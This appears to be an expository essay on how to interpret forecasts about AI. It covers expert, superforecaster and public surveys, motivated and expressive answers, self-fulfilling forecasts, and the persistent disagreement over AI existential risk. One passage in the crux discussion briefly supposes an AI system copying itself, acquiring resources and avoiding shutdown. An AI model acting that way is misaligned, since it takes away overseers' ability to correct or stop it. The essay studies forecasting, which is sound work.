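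A forecast can help to make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chip companies came to plan their research around the expected rate because falling behind would leave them with outdated products. Moore had an obvious interest in his forecast, but the rate held roughly for decades, partly because the industry believed in it.

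Pessimistic forecasts can have similar effects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had mostly failed to achieve what was promised and that much of it was unlikely to. The government cut its support for the field, which made progress in Britain less likely. People who warn of AI catastrophe also need money for safety research, and people who think those warnings distract from present harms compete for the attention of the same officials. None of this shows that any of them is insincere.

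The pressure to promise is probably strongest on people who depend on a technology without working on it directly. In a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the engineers who took the measurements knew many reasons to doubt them. Managers and users loyal to the programme but further from the laboratory were more certain, and outside critics were the most doubtful. This pattern may help explain why Tichy found more optimism in business than in universities, though he did not test that explanation. Survey organisers therefore also have reason to record what respondents do every day as well as where they work.

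### Would the answer differ if the facts did?

A social cause is not enough reason to reject a forecast. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because a teacher told them, and they are right. The cause of a belief matters if it would have produced the same belief whatever the facts were, in which case the person's answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Attitudes usually weaken the evidence without removing it. In the earlier example, hearing "likely" from an expert raised a listener's estimate from 20% to 27%. Suppose that half of those experts always say "likely" because they need the field to succeed. The probability of hearing it rises from 0.6 to 0.8 if the claim is true and from 0.4 to 0.7 if it is false, so the listener's estimate should rise only to about 22%.

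An answer of "unlikely" from the same group should still lower the estimate from 20% to about 14%, because only experts who respond to the evidence ever give that answer. For the same reason, we learn more when an AI company's chief executive says that a product will take longer than planned, or when a well-known sceptic says that progress has been faster than expected, than when either repeats their usual view.

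However, a person's interest can be hard to identify. A company that warns about its own technology may seem to be speaking against its interest, but it is also telling investors that the technology is powerful, and its warning may encourage rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

People with a stake in AI also aren't necessarily less accurate than people without one. In Todd's comparison, the leaders of AI companies were closer to the truth than superforecasters. The leaders wanted progress to be fast, but they could also see unreleased systems and knew how much money they were about to spend. Excluding everyone with a stake in AI from a survey would remove this information as well as the bias.

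Some evidence suggests that AI forecasters respond to facts. Forecasts for FrontierMath rose sharply after OpenAI announced o3, and the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave earlier dates after ChatGPT and similar systems appeared. But McGregor's participants responded just as readily to false figures. An impressive but misleading demonstration might also have led the researchers to give earlier dates, so the change in their answers doesn't show that they could tell real progress from hype.

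Facts limit the effect of attitudes much more on some questions than on others. People who disagreed widely about when full automation would arrive forecast the next year's benchmarks about equally well. They could all look up the latest scores and see how fast they were rising. Nobody can look up how far today's systems are from being able to do every task, and the answer matters a great deal to people who have built their careers on AI. McGregor expected people's wishes to influence their predictions most when the information was ambiguous and the event was important, as it is here.

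## What can the general public's forecasts tell us?

McGregor's reasoning should apply even more strongly to the general public than to AI researchers. Most people know less about AI, and AI could change their jobs and their children's schooling. The public's forecasts differ from experts', but not always in the same direction.

### The public and the experts in LEAP

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups in LEAP about AI's long-run abilities and effects. One question used Nate Silver's ten-level scale of importance, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

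| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact of AI by 2040 (level) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year when AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task at 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
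| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The experts' average of 8.06 is closest to the level for electricity, while the public's average of 7.25 is closest to the level for credit cards. The levels are not units, so we can't say how much more impact the experts expect. The public's average also changed least over nine months, rising by 0.07, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.39 for the superforecasters.

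The software questions use a measure from METR: the length of task at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff estimate this length after timing skilled people on self-contained tasks with clear instructions. The public almost agreed with the experts about the end of 2026 but expected slower progress after that. The public's forecasts rise from 3 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2037, which implies one doubling about every seven years, while the experts' two medians imply one about every three years. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

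For tasks like METR's, 2037 looks much too late. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' abilities are also getting harder to measure. The public's date is less obviously wrong for ordinary work, which some respondents may have had in mind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is well short of 80%, but up from 13% in March.

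The public had also expected slower progress in LEAP's first three surveys, in 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the public's median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark in 2030 was 50%, compared with the experts' 75%, and AI has already passed both. The public expected AI to assist with 10% of American work hours by 2030, while the experts expected 18%. The two groups' forecasts still overlap a lot. A randomly chosen expert is only 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public.

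Carelessness is probably not the main reason for the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group consistently expected more progress. The institute reports that the second survey had 1,022 public respondents, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. However, LEAP's public members are not typical of the public, since most had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, which can correct for age or education but not for their greater interest in forecasting surveys.

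An older survey found the opposite difference. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh published a survey that asked AI and robotics researchers, and readers of an online article about AI, when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The readers' median date for an even chance was 2039, while the researchers' medians were in the 2060s. People who choose to read about AI probably expect more from it than the average person does, which may explain part of the difference. AI researchers have also moved their dates much earlier since then. Either way, "the public expects too little" is not a dependable rule, since applying that lesson from LEAP to Walsh's readers would have moved their 2039 date even earlier.

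### Forecasts of AI with experiences

AI researchers and the public gave nearly the same forecasts on one question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. The researchers' median probabilities were 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The public's were 5%, 30% and 60%. Other respondents named years instead, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups. Combining the two formats showed no significant difference between the groups' median forecasts.

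The public was more doubtful than the researchers that any AI system will ever have experiences. The public's median probability that this will never happen was 25%, compared with 10% for the researchers. People who had to name a year could not answer "never", so the shared date of 2050 does not fully reflect this doubt.

This agreement probably reflects shared ignorance. AI researchers know how the systems work, but there is no accepted theory of which physical systems have experiences, and publishing at an AI conference doesn't make someone an expert on consciousness. The median respondent in each group also gave only a 60% chance that people could tell if an AI system had experiences, so nobody may ever be able to score these forecasts.

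The two groups made similar forecasts but wanted different policies. The public was more likely than researchers to agree that developers should never choose to build such systems (41% versus 17%) and to want governments to regulate them immediately (two thirds versus 41%).

### Worldviews and new information

In 2009, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues published an experiment with more than 1,800 Americans that tested whether the public's views move towards the experts' as people learn more. Polls about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, had seemed to suggest that they do, because most of the few people who had heard of it thought its benefits would exceed its risks.

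The researchers first measured each person's worldview on two scales, one running from favouring social hierarchy to favouring equality and the other from individualism to community. They then randomly gave some people only a short definition of nanotechnology and others the definition plus two paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks. People with opposite worldviews gave similar answers when they had read only the definition. The added information made hierarchical individualists more favourable and egalitarian communitarians less so. Among people who read it, a large majority of the first group but only a minority of the second thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

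Kahan and colleagues call this cultural cognition, the tendency to judge risks in ways that fit the values of one's group. Whether someone remembers the paragraph on benefits or the one on risks may depend on whether they admire private enterprise or distrust large companies. Cultural cognition also suggests another explanation for the polls, that people who already like new technologies are the ones who read about nanotechnology.

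The experiment measured opinions about benefit and risk, not dates or probabilities of particular events, so it bears more directly on LEAP's 42% figure than on its 2037 date. It also used one short text, whereas people have been hearing about AI for years. A similar experiment could give a random half of a public sample a balanced account of recent AI progress, then ask everyone for their forecast dates, hopes and fears. If people's hopes and fears differed by worldview but their dates did not, analysts would have a reason to take the public's dates more literally.

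### Answers that people don't believe

Cultural cognition changes what people believe. In expressive responding, people give an answer because it supports their side, even though they don't believe it or have no real belief about the question. A person who dislikes AI companies might say in a survey that AI will achieve nothing by 2040 without making plans based on that forecast.

The political scientist John Bullock and colleagues tested for this in 2015, using factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to disagree, such as how the economy had changed under a particular president. When they offered randomly chosen people small rewards for correct answers, the gap between the parties' answers shrank by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for answering "I don't know", it shrank by about 80%. Many people had apparently been giving answers that favored their party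 when they didn't know the correct ones.

Paying people for correct answers doesn't guarantee sincerity, since they may give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct. But the researchers could at least look up the answers to Bullock's questions. A forecast about 2050 can't be checked until then, so the organisers would have to promise a reward decades in advance. At 5% interest, $100 paid in 2050 is worth about $31 today, and respondents may reasonably doubt that anyone will still be there to pay it.

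*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* warns that respondents may use AI surveys to express preferences. LEAP therefore ties part of its payments to accuracy, which should help most with questions that resolve soon. This can't help with the question of whether AI will be "good for the US", because no outcome would settle it. Preferences might therefore have substantially influenced both the public's 42% and the experts' 57.5%. Organisers could estimate the size of this effect by paying a random half of the public respondents for accurate short-range forecasts and leaving the other half unpaid.

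### What people will do

A mistaken forecast can still be evidence of how the person who made it will behave. Economists have long used household surveys this way. The University of Michigan regularly asks Americans how much they expect prices to rise, and central banks follow the answers even though households usually forecast inflation less accurately than professionals do. People who expect higher prices may ask for higher wages or buy a car sooner, and these choices affect prices.

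The public's forecasts about AI could be useful evidence about the choices people will make in response to it. A nurse may welcome new software if she expects it to take over hospital paperwork, but resist it if she expects it to replace nurses. A student who thinks translation will soon be automatic has a reason to study something else, and a worker who expects to lose a job at 50 has a reason to save more now. The social effects of AI depend partly on millions of such decisions, and people will act on their own expectations even when experts disagree.

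Even so, it is better to ask about the behaviour directly as well. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that the median respondent in every group surveyed, from economists to the public, expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. People disagreed more within these groups than between them. But the groups wanted different policies, a disagreement that the growth forecasts alone would not have revealed. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a government job guarantee. The public supported all three.

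Two thirds of the public expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, almost the same share as among experts. These answers may be evidence from everyday experience, since people can observe their own friends and families, and AI researchers have no obvious advantage in doing so. But nobody has observed friendships after 20 years of advanced AI, and both groups may be repeating a common worry about screens and social media.

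### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a solvent bank whose customers come to believe that it will fail. They all withdraw their money, and it fails. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A prophecy can also be self-defeating, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed and take another route, leaving it clear.

Forecasts about jobs could be self-defeating. Suppose translators would face a 60% chance of mass layoffs by 2035 if nobody expected them, and that every ten percentage points of expected risk persuade enough translators to retrain to lower the chance by five points. If the public believes the probability is *p*, the actual probability is

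0.6 − 0.5*p*.

If a forecaster announces 60% and everyone believes it, the chance falls to 30% and the forecast is wrong. Only a forecast of 40% remains right once people believe it, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast like this exists under fairly general conditions, mainly that people's reactions don't jump as the forecast changes. But to find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react. A survey of the public measures the current belief, *p*, but not the effect of changing it.

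There can also be more than one self-fulfilling forecast. Shops will install a new payment system if everyone expects it to become standard, and it will then become standard, but they won't install it if nobody expects this. Either forecast would be accurate if people believed it, so a forecaster can't use accuracy to choose which one to publish.

That choice gives forecasters some power over events. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) worries about very accurate forecasts from systems that large companies control. He quotes the writer Carissa Véliz, who argues that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there.

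A forecast is also hard to grade when it leads people to prevent what it predicts. Before 2000, many engineers warned that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. The repairs clearly fixed real faults, but the warnings were probably exaggerated, since countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. If AI causes less unemployment than the public now fears, people will have to work out whether the fear was mistaken or led to precautions that worked.

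### When averaging many answers helps

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton examined 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair. The middle guess was within 1% of the true weight. Some people guessed too high and others too low, for different reasons, so their errors mostly cancelled out.

Averaging many people's forecasts of a date reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. If 1,000 people's errors are independent, average zero and are typically 20 years, the average forecast will typically be wrong by only 20/√1000 years, or about eight months. But if they have all seen the same films and headlines, and these shift everyone's date ten years earlier, the average will be about ten years too early, however many people answer. A misleading question can also cause a shared error. Asking for odds instead of percentages changed the median estimate of extinction risk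 by a factor of 750,000, and a larger sample would not have revealed which answer was better.

Averaging forecasts helps most when each person knows something the others don't. The economists David Rothschild and Justin Wolfers found that asking Americans who they think will win an election predicts the result better than asking how they will vote. Respondents answered as if each had also asked roughly 20 friends how they would vote. Few people have comparable private knowledge of when machines will be able to do every task, so most must rely on the same public sources.

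Even on short-range questions, a crowd of ordinary people is less accurate than a few skilled forecasters. Harford reports ForecastBench scores, where higher is better, of 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for the average forecast of ordinary people. In the XPT, too, the public was far less accurate than the other participants. Adding forecasters can make a group less accurate if the new ones are less skilled. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports this for AI forecasting programs. The ten best programs together scored 0.26 points per question lower than a team of human professionals, and all 274 together scored 12.08 points lower.

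Crowds on forecasting websites do better than these comparisons might suggest. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some very important areas. The platforms' users choose which questions to answer, and many have money or a reputation at stake, so they are not a sample of the public. The questions also resolved within hours to years, soon enough for users to learn from their mistakes.

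A survey of the public could make better use of what people know by asking about things they can observe themselves. An office worker can see which colleagues use AI, what they use it for and whether the manager has stopped hiring, even without being able to tell how close AI is to doing every job. Thousands of answers about different workplaces would contain more independent information than thousands of guesses about 2040, and the organisers could check those answers within a year.

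## Why do informed forecasters still disagree?

People who have studied AI closely disagree about its long-run effects. In the 2022 XPT tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. The organisers paid participants for persuading one another, but after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

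The disagreement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem recommends. Someone who learns that an equally careful person gives a probability eight times lower should usually lower their own at least a little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when no outcome will show whether they were right for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. This evidence is not conclusive, because an unbiased forecaster who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

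The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Disagreement about how fragile the world is would explain this pattern, unlike disagreement about how AI works.

Some participants blamed the tournament. In comments under the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details, and another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Perhaps a smaller and better-organised debate would have changed more minds.

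### A second attempt at persuasion

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that the institute ran in April and May 2023. In this method, opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction through AI below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI, whom the organisers expected to give at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

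Over eight weeks, the participants debated online and met members of the other camp on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
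| The same, lowest and highest at the end | 0.0001% and 2% | 2.4% and 55% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began.

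The camps understood each other's arguments fairly well by the end, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they still disagreed. This failure to persuade is not unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, and only about 34% clearly reported that anyone had changed their beliefs. Another 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

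### The search for a decisive question

The main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Most had to resolve by 2030, so participants could learn the answers fairly soon. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the organisers turned about 11 of the best into forecasting questions, and participants spent roughly ten minutes on each. They studied the four most promising questions for about an hour each. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

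One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would be expected to narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from roughly 0.1% to 1%. That tenfold increase would hardly narrow the gap of more than 20 percentage points between the two groups. If nobody found these abilities by 2030, the concerned group would worry less, because years of progress would have passed without them appearing.

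Other questions tended to matter to only one group. The concerned group would learn most from questions about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and the sceptics from the development of lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Progress on many AI abilities and near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, would not change either group's estimates much.

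The 5% covers only one question, so it does not show how much everything people learn by 2030 will narrow the disagreement. Several answers together could close more of the gap, but the organisers did not ask how participants would respond to combinations of events.

### Disagreement about the more distant future

Both the concerned group and the sceptics thought AI would very probably surpass people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Some sceptics thought that machines would also need strong physical abilities to displace humans, or that many uncommon tasks would still require people.

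The camps were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human wellbeing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement about 2100 is therefore about timing, though they also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

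The two groups' expectations rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and so considered extinction within a century unlikely. The concerned group noted that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and reasoned that a more intelligent newcomer is dangerous to everyone else. This group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

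In effect, each camp placed the burden of proof on the other. Sceptics saw the lack of demonstrated danger as a reason to keep their estimates low. Concerned participants wanted a reason to think that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and were not very reassured by the lack of disasters so far.

One of the most informative questions for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though participants may instead be following their social group.

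### Measuring how informative a question is

Question writers can try to find better cruxes by estimating each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate, given how likely each answer is. The value is low if the event in question would be startling but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but wouldn't change anyone's mind.

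One way to calculate this uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability *p*, the entropy is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

which is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. This person thinks that some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average of these two estimates is still 25%, as it should be, because a person who expected to become more worried on average should already be more worried.

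Before learning the answer, the person's uncertainty is *H*(0.25) = 0.811. Afterwards, they expect it to be 0.2 × *H*(0.062) + 0.8 × *H*(0.297) = 0.769. The question's value is the difference, 0.042. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.811, so this question is worth about 5% of the maximum.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used value of information to test whether interviews with experts produce better questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters. Each named events they considered at least 10% likely and that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned these into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how each answer would change their own estimate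 of extinction risk.

The researchers then compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions, a statistically significant difference. Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference could have been due to chance.

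The comparison was somewhat unfair to the websites, because their users often choose questions that matter in themselves rather than as signs of something else. It also depended on only eight people, all relatively sceptical about AI risk. The superforecasters were also predicting how they would change their minds, which people may be bad at. When the questions for 2030 resolve, the researchers can check whether the superforecasters respond as they expected to.

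A question can be nine times as informative as a popular one and still not be very informative. The best question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale while the response fails, scored 6.3% of the maximum, and the best website question scored 0.28%. Interviews can clearly improve the questions, but McCaslin and colleagues found no question that would come close to settling the argument about extinction.

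### AI's progress or its economic effects?

Economic forecasts can show more precisely what people disagree about. In the survey that Karger and colleagues published through the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public gave economic forecasts and estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

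The researchers wanted to know whether economic forecasts differ because people disagree about how fast AI will progress or about what it will do to the economy. Suppose Leila gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Max gives it 50%. Both expect the economy to grow by 6% a year if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Leila's overall forecast is 2.4% and Max's is 4%, but they disagree only about how likely rapid progress is, so they will agree about growth once they know whether it happened.

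Now suppose that both give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but with it Leila expects 4% and Max expects 8%. Their overall forecasts are 2.6% and 3.8%, and they disagree only about how much rapid progress would raise growth. Learning that progress was rapid would widen the gap between their forecasts from 1.2 percentage points to 4.

To separate these two kinds of disagreement, the researchers divided up the variance, the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean. In the example, suppose Leila and Max each think their growth forecasts would typically be off by one point even if they knew how AI had progressed. This adds 1² = 1 to the variance. Their probabilities of rapid progress are each 0.2 away from the average of 0.3, and rapid progress changes growth by four points, so disagreement about AI adds (0.2 × 4)² = 0.64. Their forecasts of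 growth under rapid progress are each two points away from the average of 6%, but these forecasts apply only in the 30% of cases with rapid progress, so disagreement about economics adds 0.3 × 2² = 1.2. The remaining variance comes from each forecaster's uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid.

| Source of variance | Leila and Max disagree about AI | Leila and Max disagree about economics | Economists' growth forecasts for 2030 |
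|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth, given AI's progress | 1.00 (23%) | 1.00 (18%) | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth, given AI's progress | 0 | 1.20 (22%) | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about AI's progress | 2.72 (62%) | 3.36 (60%) | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about AI's progress | 0.64 (15%) | 0 | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts came from uncertainty that individual economists acknowledged. Disagreement between them made up 16.4% of the variance, and nearly all of that disagreement was about economic effects. In forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about effects made up 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about AI's progress made up only 0.2%.

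This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about AI rather than economics. The economists did disagree about AI, with the middle half of their estimates of the probability of slow progress running from about 17% to 60%. But this disagreement added little to the spread of their growth forecasts because, on average, they expected rapid progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point. If they had expected it to add ten, the same disagreement about its probability would have contributed a hundred times as much variance. The result might therefore be different in a group with more people who expect explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the most extreme views.

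The scenarios could also have hidden some disagreement about AI. Each scenario combined mental abilities with robotics, so two economists who imagined rapid progress may have pictured different machines. The calculation also grouped slow and moderate progress together. If Leila expected slow progress and Max expected moderate progress, it would wrongly count any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. But the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress were only 0.6 points apart. Even if half the economists had been certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, this would have contributed only about 4% of the total variance. The conclusion therefore seems sound for these economists.

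The forecasters' written reasons support this. They often expected businesses to take decades to adopt AI fully, as happened with electricity, and pointed to shortages of energy and chips. In February 2026, economists in LEAP gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, twice the figure in this study, but their median growth forecast for 2030 was also 2.5%.

### Which disagreements could evidence reduce?

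*Why They Disagree* (2025) suggests that most disagreements about AI are not about values, though some might be. It used an automated method to map arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that the speakers disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the adversarial collaboration supports the same conclusion. One sceptic in it thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

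Evidence best resolves disagreements about facts that people will soon be able to observe. In a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, published in August 2025, METR asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so a single test result would remove most of the difference.

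It would not settle what faster progress would do to society. The same study asked how likely extreme events were, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, did not close the gap. The two groups had different models of how technology affects the world, much as the economists did. Researchers can test parts of such a model, for example by measuring how quickly companies adopt AI and whether their output rises. But a model that fits these data may still fail for machines far more capable than today's.

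Some apparent disagreements come from differing definitions, and clearer questions would resolve these better than new data. In METR's study, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that machines had reached human-level general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on this. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration considered extremely bad outcomes from AI about five times as likely as extinction, so this person could seem much more or less worried depending on the question. The collaboration's own participants differed by a factor of about 170 on existential catastrophe but still by a factor of 32 on the death of most of humanity, so definitions explain only part of their disagreement.

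The hardest disagreements to reduce are about priors, the probabilities people hold before they consider a new piece of evidence. Their careers, communities and reading of history may influence these. Suppose the median sceptic, who gives an AI catastrophe a 0.12% probability, and the median concerned participant, who gives it 20%, see the same alarming event. Both agree that the event is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. Under Bayes' theorem, the sceptic's probability rises to about 1.2% and the concerned participant's to about 71%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70, even though they interpreted the evidence identically.

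Strong enough evidence would eventually bring the sceptic and the concerned participant together, but the sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 800 to reach 50%. Reassuring evidence could also narrow the gap. Evidence ten times as likely if no catastrophe were coming as if one were would lower the concerned participant's forecast from 20% to about 2.4%. A long period in which very capable AI systems remained under control might provide such evidence, but the two would first have to agree on how surprising that period would be if a catastrophe were still coming.

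## How should disagreeing forecasts be weighed?

At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. An official who reads both numbers can side with one camp, combine the numbers, or consider them separately. Philosophers have mostly studied the related problem of how two people should respond to their own disagreement.

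### Splitting the difference or holding firm

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends judging a horse race. Each thinks the other is an equally good judge, but one becomes confident that Horse A won and the other that Horse B did. Elga argues that each should now think the other is just as likely to be right. This equal-weight view holds that people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own, where a peer is someone they consider as likely as themselves to be right.

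Elga's main argument is that rejecting this leads to an absurd conclusion. If each friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements each could conclude, without checking any results, that they had been right in about 70 of them and were therefore the better judge. This is absurd because the disagreements alone don't show who made the mistakes.

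Christensen (2007) defends a similar view in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, with an example closer to forecasting. Two meteorologists with equally good Brier scores study the same data, and one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Christensen thinks both should revise their forecasts unless one has a special reason to think they had an advantage this time. He sees this as good news, since other people's opinions give us a chance to correct our own mistakes.

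Critics object that the equal-weight view would leave people with no opinions on anything controversial. Elga replies that in messy disputes, people seldom regard their opponents as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, whether people have souls, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the questions related to abortion, so even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion itself, she has grounds to think Beth is less likely than she is to be right about it.

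This reply lets people keep their convictions, but it makes the equal-weight view little help with AI risk. The sceptics and the concerned participants also disagreed about how fast the world changes and how much to trust long theoretical arguments, so each camp could decline to treat the other as peers and keep its own forecast.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that the view also applies to disagreement about itself. Many capable philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident that it is true. Christensen admitted in an interview with 3:16 AM that he is probably a bit more confident in his view than it implies he should be.

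Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, argues that the original evidence should still count after people discover that they disagree. Suppose two people study evidence that makes a claim 20% likely, and one concludes 20% while the other concludes 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, so the person who reasoned well has to move as far as the person who reasoned badly. If they had concluded 70% and 90% when the evidence supported only 30%, they would settle on 80%, and this would be reasonable on the equal-weight view.

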